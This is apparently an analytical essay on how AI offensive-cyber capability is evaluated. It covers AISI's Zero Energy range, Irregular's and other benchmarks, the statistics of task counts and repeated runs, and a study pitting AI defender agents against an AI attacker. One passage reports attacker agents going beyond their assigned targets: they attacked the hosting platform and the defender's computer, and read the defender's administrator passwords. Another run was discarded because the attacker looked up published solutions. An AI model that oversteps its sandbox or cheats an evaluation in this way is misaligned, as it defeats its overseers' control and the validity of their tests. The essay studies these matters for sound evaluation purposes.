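The hardest of these ranges is Zero Energy, whose first results AISI published on 1 December 2026. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps over five months, and the NCSC helped review the security design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with three separate parts for office work, system management and research. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that blocks malicious programs on individual computers (endpoint protection). According to TecnoAndroid's *GPT 6.2 Astra buca una rete protetta in 5 ore*, an intruder who controls the office computers does not have the same rights in the research part.

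Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no planted route. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports second-hand that the NCSC's reviewers found no complete route to the goal, a credential belonging to the administrator of the research systems. AISI told the models what to obtain but gave them no hints, human help or internet access.

Leaving out the planted route makes a range more realistic, because real networks don't come with a prepared chain of flaws, but it also makes results harder to interpret and score. Nobody knows beforehand whether the range can be solved. If every model had failed, AISI could not have told whether the models were too weak or the network had no exploitable route. There is also no list of planned steps to give partial credit for, so each run counts only as a success or a failure.

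Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and Help Net Security give the results.

| Model | Completed runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and its slowest took almost 59 hours. Several headlines gave the model's time as five hours, which was true only of the fastest run. The costs cover only the use of the model, at OpenAI's public prices, and leave out the computers that hosted the range.

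AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. But the range "was solved the first time we used it", the institute said, as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI had repeatedly raised its forecasts during the year. Progress was still faster than the revised forecasts.

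Zero Energy was therefore at its ceiling for the two newest models from the start. Their success rates distinguish them from GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, but not from each other. Eleven successes in eleven runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 76%, and twelve in twelve with 78%. The two models still differ in time and cost, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run was almost three times as fast as the other model's. AISI could keep using the range for a while by scoring speed, much as ARC-AGI-3 scores the number of actions. That would help rank the models but not judge how dangerous the next one is, because a faster success on this network doesn't show whether the model could break into a better protected network.

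Within one generation, models went from failing every attempt to succeeding at every attempt. An item response model would also predict this jump for a single pass-or-fail task if GPT-5.6 Sol's ability was well below the task's difficulty and the abilities of both Astra models were well above it. A set of cyber ranges of graded difficulty would be more likely to include one that a model solves only some of the time, but each range might take months to build.

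AISI considers how the models worked as important as the result. The models formed hypotheses about the unfamiliar systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in any earlier range. The design of the range may partly explain this, because a model can follow a planted route by finding the next prepared flaw, whereas it had to do research to make progress in Zero Energy.

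### What the Zero Energy result leaves open

Some features of the test made it easier than a real attack on a well-run company. The most important was a router configuration error, which AISI's review had missed, that let the models reach internal servers from their starting machine without first breaking into outward-facing computers. The models still had no login details. The result therefore shows what they can do once they have some access, but gives little evidence of whether they could get it. AISI plans to isolate the network better and to test two starting positions in the next version, one outside the network and one inside.

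The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because the feature did not work well in the simulation. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services, real users or old equipment. Some of these omissions may have made the attack harder, since old equipment and careless users often give intruders a way in. The runs ended when a model obtained the credential, so they did not test whether it could steal data or cause damage.

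OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off during the test. This is the right choice for measuring what a model can do, but the public versions would refuse many of the requests involved. AISI says a better harness, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the results, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair for the models' skill on this network, but the results can't be a lower bound on their success against real companies, because the head start and the missing updates helped the models.

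In Zero Energy, no security team or AI agent watched the network for intruders or responded to them, although the endpoint protection did react to the attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra had a median of 15 hours to try out ideas, and a failed experiment used only time and computing power. An alert security team might have detected it from some of those failures.

The NCSC drew a similarly limited conclusion in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, wrote that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, as Infosecurity Magazine reports in *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some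 British companies on their own. He thought such attacks would be detectable, but detection only helps if the defenders respond in time.

### Where headroom was left

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cyber skills, worked with OpenAI to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on three sets of tests, and reported the results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The Atomic set has 22 short tasks in three groups, each covering one kind of skill. CyScenarioBench has ten long scenarios in which the model has to plan and recover from mistakes. FrontierCyber has 226 challenges on current software and hardware, with no planted flaws.

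| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: finding and using flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber | 15% | 38% |

Two of the Atomic groups are saturated, but the other tests show that a benchmark without an opponent can still have headroom. GPT-6 Astra did not solve 140 of the FrontierCyber challenges, including all that Irregular had labelled Elite. But difficulty was hard to predict. Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard than on Easy. Benchmark owners therefore can't rely on experts' labels alone to choose tasks just above the level of the best models.

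Irregular also concludes that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with the result on Zero Energy, which AISI calls a hardened network, and with OpenAI's report that Astra built working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system in expert-led tests. The word "hardened" has no fixed meaning across these tests, and the starting access, budget and amount of human guidance may also have differed. Until evaluators describe their targets more precisely, the word is of little use for comparing results.

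The evasion score, which measures how well a model avoids detection or blocking by a target's defences, is the most relevant to tests with an opponent. Astra scored only one point higher than its predecessor on evasion, though it was far better at almost everything else Irregular measured. This suggests that a model can get better at breaking in without getting much better at staying hidden. If so, a test in which someone watches for the attacker would still leave room for improvement that ordinary tasks no longer do, which fits RAND's call for active defenders.

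But the evidence for this is limited. Irregular doesn't report the number of evasion tasks or a margin of error. Astra solved 20 of the 22 Atomic tasks at least once, and its averages in the other two groups were perfect, so both unsolved tasks were in the evasion group. That group must have at least five tasks, because its average was 52% even with two scores of zero. If it has exactly five, Astra succeeded about 87% of the time on the other three, and the two unsolved tasks account for most of the apparent headroom. If it has seven, the standard error could be as large as 19 points, which would make even a considerable improvement hard to detect.

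Those two tasks might also be faulty, as some CORE-Bench tasks were. Every model scores zero on a broken task, but also on a sound task that is far too hard. Irregular could tell the difference by checking whether a skilled person can solve the two tasks.

Even a sound set of evasion tasks would not show how well models do against a reacting opponent, because getting past fixed security software is a different problem from hiding from a defender who notices something odd and changes the network in response. The models that solved Zero Energy did so with endpoint protection running. To measure how much difficulty a defender adds, an evaluator would have to run the same models on the same network with and without one. Neither AISI nor Irregular did this in these tests.

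## What a larger set of tasks can and cannot restore

Adding tasks to a benchmark reduces sampling error, but it broadens the range of skills tested only if the new tasks require skills the old ones left out, and it creates headroom only if the new tasks are harder. CyberGym's 1,507 tasks kept its sampling error small, but companies claimed scores above 90% within eighteen months of its release.

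### How many tasks it takes to separate two systems

In the Rasch model, the chance of solving a task depends only on the system's ability minus the task's difficulty. Suppose two systems have abilities of 3 and 4. A tester wants to show that the second is better, at the usual 5% significance level and with 80% power, which means that the test would detect the difference four times out of five. If the systems' expected scores are *P*₁ and *P*₂, the tester needs about this many tasks:

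*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*P*₁(1 − *P*₁) + *P*₂(1 − *P*₂)] / (*P*₁ − *P*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power.

| Difficulty of every task | Score of the weaker system | Score of the stronger system | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 98.2% | 570 |
| 2 | 73.1% | 88.1% | 106 |
| 3.5 | 37.8% | 62.2% | 62 |
| 7 | 1.8% | 4.7% | 570 |

Telling two models apart takes about a ninth as many tasks when the tasks' difficulty is halfway between the models' abilities as it does when the tasks are easy. Tasks that are far too hard are as inefficient for this purpose as tasks that are far too easy.

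Near the ceiling, the number of tasks needed to separate two systems is roughly inversely proportional to their failure rate. If both systems gain two more units of ability, they score 99.3% and 99.8% on tasks of difficulty 0, and separating them takes about 4,000 such tasks. A benchmark must therefore roughly double in size each time the systems halve their failure rate. Adding tasks of the same difficulty does not increase the headroom, because a system's expected score is the same on 5,000 of them as on 500.

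Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger test sets or harder examples to make the gaps between models exceed the measurement error. If a hard task costs more than nine times as much to write and check as an easy one, using 570 easy tasks is cheaper for this comparison. But comparing a later pair of systems, two units more able, would require seven times as many easy tasks.

The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent and that each system gets its own random sample of them. In practice, all systems usually take the same test, so the tester can compare their results task by task. If the tasks vary in difficulty, both systems tend to fail the same ones, so part of the chance variation cancels out. With the same average scores and a correlation of 0.5 between the two systems' results, the required number of tasks falls to about 310 if they are easy or 31 if they are hard. This comparison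 requires each system's result on every task, but developers often publish only averages.

Tasks that test other skills add headroom only if the systems are weak at those skills. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on Irregular's short attack tasks but 52% on its evasion tasks, so an institute that had tested only attack skills would have gained headroom by adding evasion. It would have to report evasion separately, because if evasion tasks made up a tenth of the benchmark, a 20-point improvement in evasion would raise the overall score by only two points.

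### Repeated runs and new environments

When a new environment takes months to build, testers may prefer to run the old ones more often. Repeated runs remove only part of the uncertainty. Suppose a tester runs a system *r* times in each of *k* environments, such as simulated networks. The variance of the average score is

σ²_between / *k* + σ²_within / (*k* × *r*)

The between-environment variance measures how much the system's true success rate differs from one environment to the next. The within-environment variance is the chance variation between runs in the same environment. More runs per environment reduce only the error that comes from within-environment variance.

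Suppose a system succeeds half the time on average, and its true success rate varies across environments with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The variance between environments is then 0.09, and the variance within them is 0.16.

| Environments | Runs in each | Total runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 24 | 13.4 |
| 8 | 30 | 240 | 10.9 |
| 8 | Unlimited | – | 10.6 |
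| 24 | 1 | 24 | 10.2 |
| 80 | 3 | 240 | 4.2 |

One run in each of 24 environments gives a more precise average than any number of runs in eight.

The result on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, is an extreme case because it comes from a single network. GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer of the two models that solved it, succeeded in all 12 completed runs. A system with a true success rate of 78% would do this about 5% of the time, so the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on Astra's success rate on that network is about 78%. A hundred more successes would raise this bound close to 100% but would provide no evidence about success on other networks.

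The 12 runs were all on one network, so they count as only one success in one trial when the question is how the model would do on well-secured networks in general. The same calculation then gives a lower bound of 5%, and even that assumes AISI picked the network at random. If the model had broken into 12 randomly chosen networks in one attempt each, the 78% lower bound would apply to all the networks AISI drew them from. Repeated runs are still useful because they show how reliable, fast and expensive the model is on a given network.

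### Tasks built from real vulnerabilities

Real software has many known flaws, but turning one into a task takes work. In Stanford CRFM's *BountyBench* (2025), a benchmark built from real systems, each vulnerability comes with at least one working attack, at least one repair and a program that verifies the attack, and further tests check that the software still works. *BountyBench* describes adding tasks as "highly labor-intensive".

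Known flaws also risk contamination, because their fixes are usually public and a later model may have trained on them. Using only recent flaws reduces that risk but leaves fewer to choose from. OpenAI's rebuilt version of ExploitBench, which used recent flaws, had 20 tasks.

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) combines known flaws with unpublished ones. Six senior security experts helped build the benchmark, which the team released openly in June 2026. One part has 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. Of these, 56 were publicly known, 18 were zero-days (flaws not yet public), and the team planted the other 36. The team reported the zero-days to the software's developers before including them, and in some cases waited for a fix.

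The other part consists of eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. Only 43 belong to a planned attack route, and the other 113 are decoys. Some of the networks have security software or an AI agent that acts as a defender, so the defenses add to the difficulty of the tasks.

Six systems tried each task three times. They received only a starting address, with no hints.

| System | Web flaws, average | Web flaws, solved at least once | Networks, average | Networks, solved at least once |
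|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 28.2% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5% | 26.4% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 12.4% | 20.9% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2% | 18.2% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 15.5% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 3.0% | 8.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

With the most detailed hints, GPT-5.5 averaged 33.0% on the web flaws and 46.3% on the networks.

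The benchmark has far fewer tasks than CyberGym, but its best scores at release were about as low. Much of the difficulty comes from finding the flaws before using them. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page but only 11% of those six interactions away. Telling the systems which pages were vulnerable raised scores by up to 21.8 points. The scores do not show how much room for improvement is left for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, which came out three months later.

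Eight networks are too few to rank the systems that scored below GPT-5.5. In the single-attempt results, Qwen-3.7-Max came second and Claude Opus 4.7 tied for fourth. When results were averaged over three attempts, Claude came second and Qwen third. Liu and colleagues left out 12 runs in which Claude refused to attack. The machines within a network are not independent tests, because a system that fails to get past one may never reach the next.

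### Variants generated from existing tasks

Software can produce new tasks much faster than experts can. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang et al., 2026) used AI agents to combine single vulnerabilities into networks that an attacker must cross in three steps. An agent first attacked 257 known vulnerable programs individually and succeeded with 239. The system recorded what each attack required and what access it gave. It then looked for sequences in which each attack provided what the next one needed, and rejected 21,949 of 23,789 proposed combinations. Finally, an agent with instructions for every individual attack tried to complete each of the remaining 1,840 networks, and the team kept the 1,148 in which it succeeded.

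Setting up a network and checking it for the first time took 16 minutes on average, whereas AISI and SpecterOps spent five months on Zero Energy. In a sample of 150 accepted networks, the planted flaws behaved like the originals in 97.3% of cases.

The 1,148 networks contain less variety than 1,148 separate designs would. They are built from 287 attack sequences, each placed in four networks that differ only in their other machines. The sequences draw on 213 vulnerabilities, so each vulnerability appears in an average of about four sequences. Each sequence follows one of five network layouts. The best of the four tested models, Kimi-K3, completed 55.7% of the networks. The standard error of that score is 1.5 points if the four versions of a sequence count as independent tests, but 2.9 points if they always give the same result. The true standard error is probably in between. Kimi-K3's lead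 of 14.5 points over the next model, GLM-5.2, is significant in either case.

Most of the headroom came from giving models less information. Kimi-K3 scored 55.7% when it was told which programs were vulnerable and to what, but 15.4% on the same networks when it was told just the entry address and the goal. Increasing the number of visible machines from about 7 to 50 lowered scores by only about ten points.

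The acceptance rule also limits how hard the tasks can be. It excludes any network that the guided agent fails to complete, whether the network is impossible or only difficult. When Kimi-K3 retried 150 of the rejected networks, it completed 12. The rule guarantees that every task has a solution, but it discards some of the hardest ones. The tasks were still difficult for the tested models because those models did not get the instructions. A much stronger model might not need the instructions, and then more networks of this kind would add little.

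### New tasks from live competitions

Human hacking competitions regularly supply new puzzles. A model that enters while a contest is running can't have memorised published solutions, because none exist yet, and the human teams' results show how hard each puzzle is. GPT-5's 25th place in one of the hardest contests of 2025 is stronger evidence of skill than the same success on old puzzles would be.

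However, every contest has different puzzles, so scores from different contests are not directly comparable. A tester could enter an older model each time as a reference, or compare models to the human teams, but the teams also change and may use AI. The number of puzzles depends on the organisers, who design them for people with a day or two to spend. Once models beat the best human teams, new contests of the same kind will provide fresh tasks but little room to measure further improvement.

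### Targets with no planted flaw

The designers' own knowledge does not limit how hard FrontierCyber can be, because Irregular often does not know of a solution to the challenges it sets. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges. According to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, each challenge has three fixed parts. The environment is a real system, such as a phone, a database or a hosted service, and usually keeps its normal defences. The objective is a result that a program can verify, such as reading a hidden value. The configuration sets the model's starting access, tools, information and budget. Irregular does not tell the model where to look.

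When a challenge has no known solution, Irregular has to predict how hard it is. It considers the programming language, how much of the code the model can see, how closely experts have examined that code, how often people have found flaws in it, the likely number of steps and the strength of the defences. For a phone, it starts from the most similar piece of software and adjusts the estimate. Because a single prediction can easily be wrong, it then compares the predictions with the models' results across the whole set. GPT-6 Astra scored higher on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, which shows that the predictions are still rough.

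Partial credit makes failed attempts more informative. For example, a phone's web browser should not be able to find out which other apps are installed, so Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past one of the browser's restrictions. Experts review such cases with help from an AI system that they calibrate against their own grading. Unlike Zero Energy, the benchmark therefore has more than two possible results per challenge, but the partial scores depend on judgement as well as automatic checks.

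Real software changes, so Irregular ties each evaluation to a dated snapshot of the challenges, software versions and scoring rules. A snapshot can still become easier within months as people publish flaws in its software. In one challenge in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, developers had added a fix to the program's public code 55 minutes before the test began. The model noticed the fix, inferred that the installed version still had the flaw, and solved the challenge. Irregular therefore says that models are comparable only if they are tested on the same snapshot at the same time.

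GPT-5.6 Sol's FrontierCyber score rose from 19 of 197 challenges (9.6%) in its first evaluation to 34 of 226 (15.0%) when Irregular later tested it alongside GPT-6 Astra. The 29 additional challenges could explain the whole increase, and so could changes in the software or the harness. Chance could also explain it, because the gap is only about 1.7 standard errors if the two sets are treated as separate samples. Tracking progress on FrontierCyber therefore requires retesting an older model each time, as Irregular did.

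In the first evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 each solved all 22 of Irregular's short Atomic tasks at least once. If Irregular used the same 22 tasks in the second evaluation, the two evasion tasks that GPT-6 Astra never solved are difficult or unreliable rather than impossible. However, GPT-5.6 Sol's averages were four to six points lower in all three groups in the second evaluation, so Irregular may have changed some of the tasks.

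The highest possible score on FrontierCyber is unknown because nobody knows how many of its unsolved challenges have a solution. Jiang and colleagues include a generated network only if a guided agent has solved it. This proves that every included network is solvable, but it excludes networks that the agent could not solve. FrontierCyber also loses discovery tasks as flaws are found, because Irregular reports each new flaw to the software's makers, who can repair it. The benchmark can keep the old version of the software, but the task then tests whether a model can use a known flaw rather than discover one.

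### The shortage of long tasks

The research organisation METR estimates AI systems' 50% time horizons, mostly on software and research tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes its first task set, which had 170 tasks from three collections. METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. This made the estimates for strong models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The added long tasks explain the improvement better than the larger total does, because a system this capable solves nearly all the short tasks.

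The new set also changed METR's estimates for models it had already tested. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. METR attributes the changes mainly to the different tasks and to random variation between runs. The revised estimates make the growth from GPT-4 to GPT-5 look 2.4 to 3.6 times as large as before. Anyone who enlarges a benchmark therefore has to retest old models on the new set before drawing a trend.

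The set soon had too few long tasks again. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so one more success raises the success rate on those tasks by 20 percentage points. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. If horizons grow about tenfold a year, as the forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates, that 6.5-fold range covers almost ten months of progress.

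The choice of statistical method matters more when there are few informative tasks. METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that keeps estimates from becoming extreme when data are scarce. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones, according to METR's (2026) post on modelling assumptions. The tasks are also related to each other. They come from about 80 families, and each model typically attempts a task eight times, according to a summary of that post by the website 4o4 AI. This gives more than 1,800 results per model, but closer to 80 independent situations.

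Long tasks are expensive partly because people have to be timed doing them. METR averages completion times over successful human attempts only, and for some tasks it has to use expert estimates instead. Timing three people on a 40-hour task takes three working weeks of labor, even if all of them succeed.

Long cyber tasks are scarce for similar reasons. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes how the company studies real incidents, maps the attackers' possible decisions and builds new private environments around them. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* reported that no tested model had solved any scenario in its new suite, which appears to be the same benchmark. GPT-6 Astra later solved nine of CyScenarioBench's ten scenarios at least once. The scenarios were hard enough to leave headroom through several generations of models, but ten scenarios allow only a rough comparison,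 and most of them can no longer show that a task is out of reach.

### Faulty tasks in large sets

Adding tasks lowers the effective ceiling if a larger share of the new ones are faulty. Suppose a benchmark has 500 carefully checked tasks, 2% of which are impossible because of a fault. Its owner adds 1,000 less carefully checked tasks, 10% of which are impossible. The effective ceiling falls from 98% to 92.7%. The smaller sampling error also makes differences between the top systems look more reliable, even if those differences come from how each system handles the faulty tasks.

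OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 shows how large this effect can be. The benchmark has 500 programming tasks that human reviewers had already screened. OpenAI examined the 138 that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no correct solution could pass them, a perfect system would score at most 84%.

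A model can still pass such a task by writing exactly what the test expects, either by luck or because it remembers the original fix. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training. A score above 84% could therefore come from contamination rather than greater skill.

Small error rates in a task set matter most when a tester wants to show that a system is very reliable. To support a success rate above 99% with 95% confidence, a system has to solve 299 tasks in a row. If 1% of the tasks are impossible, a perfect system would fail about three. Adding tasks with the same error rate would only give a more precise estimate of a maximum score that is too low, so the benchmark's owner has to find and repair the faulty tasks. Starting with the tasks that all strong systems fail is efficient, but it misses faulty tasks that systems pass for the wrong reason.

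## How an environment with a reacting opponent works

Adding tasks to a benchmark leaves its targets passive, so an attacker can try one idea after another without anyone responding. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) put AI defenders into simulated networks and compared how far the same attacker got with and without them. Most of the team work for Alias Robotics, which develops AI agents for computer security, and others work for CYBER RANGES, which builds simulated networks for military, government and business training.

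### One run, step by step

One of the networks models a healthcare provider and a government agency. It has about 15 machines in six segments, separate firewalls for each organisation, and software that collects security alerts from all the machines. The designers also planted traces of an earlier break-in, including a malicious program that still ran.

The attacker tested was Claude Opus 4.6, which worked from its own computer. It could start helper agents and share findings with them. It had the network's outward-facing addresses but no map of the network and no passwords for the machines inside. A person started the run with one message and gave no advice, but typed "continue" if the model stopped to wait for instructions.

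The defender was another copy of Claude Opus 4.6 in the same harness. It had a full map, administrator passwords for every machine and access to the alerts. At regular intervals it read the logs and the network traffic and chose a response. It could add firewall rules, stop programs, change passwords, isolate a machine or set up a decoy.

The defender started 30 minutes before the attacker. In that time it removed the malicious program and added 17 firewall rules. Once the attack began, the attacker's scans set off more than 4,000 alerts. The defender noticed the attack after 32 minutes, and 16 minutes later it had blocked the attacker's address on two firewalls and three mail servers. The attacker spent about six more hours looking for a way around the block. The team ended the run after 6 hours and 53 minutes because the attacker was making no progress.

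The team measured the outcome by the number of machines the attacker fully controlled, which was zero in this run. A zero could mean that the defender stopped the attack, that the network was too difficult, or that the software crashed. The team therefore combined both agents' logs into a single timeline.

Testers also have to keep the two sides apart. In early runs, an attacker that could not reach its targets instead attacked the platform hosting the range and the defender's computer. In one run, both agents shared a computer, and the attacker found the defender's instructions on it, which included the administrator passwords. The team then gave each agent a separate machine and told the attacker which systems were off limits. Without these changes, the score would partly have measured how well the testers had secured their own equipment.

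### How much an opponent can react

| Opponent | What it does during the attack | Does it respond the same way each time? |
|---|---|---|
| Logging only | Records events | It does not respond |
| Automatic blocking | Applies a fixed rule, such as a lockout after several failed logins | Yes |
| Scripted response | Follows a prepared plan for each type of alert | Yes, if the alerts are the same |
| Trained defender | Picks from a list of actions, using a strategy learned in simulated attacks | Largely |
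| AI agent | Investigates and writes its own commands | No |
| Human team | Investigates, discusses and improvises | No, and it learns between runs |

Logging is easy to add to an existing range and shows whether an attack was noticeable, but it does not count as a reacting opponent. Automatic blocking, such as the endpoint protection in AISI's Zero Energy range, is the simplest kind of reaction. Once an attacker has worked out a fixed blocking rule, it can rely on that rule for the rest of the run, much as a player can in ARC-AGI-3.

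Automated opponents are older than language-model agents. In the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, programs competed on an isolated network to find and repair flaws without human help. CybORG, from 2021, is a training environment where attackers and defenders learn by trial and error. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues review this work and mention an experiment in another simulator, where defenders that trained alongside attackers coped better with sophisticated attacks. They also point out that such defenders choose from abstract actions that do not carry over to real networks.

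A defender based on a language model can use ordinary commands on an ordinary network, without special training for each network. Some networks in AgentCyberRange have such a defender. Human teams are closest to what an attacker would face at a well-run company, but every run takes hours of specialists' time. They are also hard to keep constant between runs, because a team that has seen one attack will be better prepared for the next.

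### Results with and without a defender

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues first tested the attacker alone, on two training networks from Hack The Box. Claude Opus 4.5 captured all five flags on the smaller one in 77 minutes. On the larger one, Claude Opus 4.6 captured 14 of 27 flags in about eight hours. Another run captured 19, but the team rejected it because the attacker had looked up published solutions.

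Hack The Box does not let users add a defender to these networks, so the second phase used other platforms. One was MHBench, an open-source collection of simulated networks, where each run lasted 60 minutes. Without a defender, Claude Opus 4.6 captured 67 of the 164 flags across eight networks. The team then tried three defender placements on two of the eight networks: one defender on a single machine that looked like a bottleneck, a separate defender on every machine, and one central defender with control of all the machines.

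| Defender | Flags captured, 6 machines | Flags captured, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| On one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| On every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| Central | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

With Claude Opus 4.6 as the central defender, model use cost $2.81 on the small network and $1.31 on the large one. Separate defenders achieved the same result for $11 on the small network and $63 on the large one.

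The paper's introduction describes both results as a fall from 100% to 0%, but without a defender the attacker had captured only 67% of the flags on the larger network. The results table also reports a 33% defensive success rate for runs in which the attacker captured 20 of 30 flags, the same number as without a defender.

Defending one machine had little effect on the larger network because its ten web servers had the same flaw, and the other nine remained open. In another run, the attacker never reached the database server where the defender was. An environment can therefore contain a reacting opponent that the tested system never meets, and a reader could not tell this from the score alone.

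The team also used two professional networks from CYBER RANGES, the two-organisation network described above and one that models a technology company. The defender was either Claude Opus 4.6 or the smaller alias2-mini, which Alias Robotics developed for customers who want to run a model on their own computers. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6.

| Network | Defender | Length of session | Machines taken |
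|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None | 5 h 4 min | 6 of 13 |
| Company | None | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Company | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| Company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Two organisations | None | 4 h 10 min | 3 of 15 |
| Two organisations | None | 11 h 24 min | 8 of 15 |
| Two organisations | None | 10 h 5 min | 3 of 15 |
| Two organisations | None | 22 h 18 min | 16 (one outside the original list of 15) |
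| Two organisations | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| Two organisations | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

The paper's main claims are that the defender reduced the number of machines the attacker took from 16 to none on one network and from 11 to 6, a 45% drop, on the other. The first comparison is unfair because the attacker had less than seven hours against the defender. Without a defender, it needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take 16 machines, and the later sessions may have built on the earlier ones. In its shortest session without a defender, it took only three machines.

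The 45% figure comes from comparing the defended session with the better of two undefended ones. The other undefended session also ended with six machines, but crashing workstations had held the attacker back.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also report that the defender tripled the time the attacker needed on the company network, from about 4 hours to 12. But elsewhere they report that the attacker took over the central account system after 4.5 hours, so the 12-hour session length probably overstates the delay.

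According to the abstract, defenders reduced the attacker's success to between 0 and 55%. The 55% is the six machines as a share of the earlier 11. The range leaves out the defenders on single machines, against which the attacker kept at least two thirds of its flags, and alias2-mini on the company network, against which the attacker lost nothing.

On the professional networks, the team ran one session for each combination of network and defender. They do not state how many runs each MHBench result is based on. They acknowledge that an AI defender behaves differently from run to run and that a sound evaluation would need repeated runs. They declare no competing interests, although their employers build and sell the kinds of system the paper tests.

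### Hardening or reaction

A defender can lower the attacker's score by securing the network in advance (hardening) or by responding to what the attacker does. Only responding requires an opponent, since a designer could build a hardened network once and use it as a static range.

On MHBench, hardening probably explains most of the effect, because the defender finished most of its work before the attacker would normally have captured its first flag. On the small network, the central defender secured all six machines within three minutes, while the attacker needed 29 minutes to capture its first flag when there was no defender. On the large network, the first flag took 22 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 finished its initial hardening in 4 to 15 minutes.

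On the large network, the defenders blocked incoming connections by default, which made every server unreachable. This kept attackers out, but it also kept customers from using the servers. The team did not measure whether the services still worked, so a defender could have earned the same perfect score by switching off the network.

To separate hardening from reaction, a tester could let the defender prepare the network, save a copy, switch the defender off and run the attacker on the copy. This gives one of four conditions:

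| | No defender during the attack | Defender active during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | A | B |
| Hardened network | C | D |

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared conditions A and D, which measures the combined effect of hardening (the difference between A and C) and reaction (the difference between C and D). If the attacker does as badly in C as in D, the tester can use the hardened copy without the defender. Condition B, in which the defender has no head start and may act only in response to alerts, would show what reaction achieves by itself.

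A defender prepares the network a little differently each time, so the tester should save several of the prepared versions and run the attacker on each, with and without the defender. In a range with a known route to the goal, such as those in SpecterOps' *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations*, the tester can also check whether the defender has closed that route before the attack starts.

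The closest thing to this control happened by accident in alias2-mini's session on the two-organisation network. The model put its blocking rules on its own computer instead of the firewalls, watched the wrong part of the network, and did not detect the attacker in more than four and a half hours. The attacker still took no machines, which Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute to protections the network already had, such as strong passwords and limits on login attempts. alias2-mini therefore got the same score as a defender that found and blocked the attacker within 48 minutes, even though it contributed almost nothing.

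The timeline shows that the Opus defender reacted during its session on this network. But the attacker also failed when nobody responded, so that session does not show that the reaction was necessary to stop the attack.

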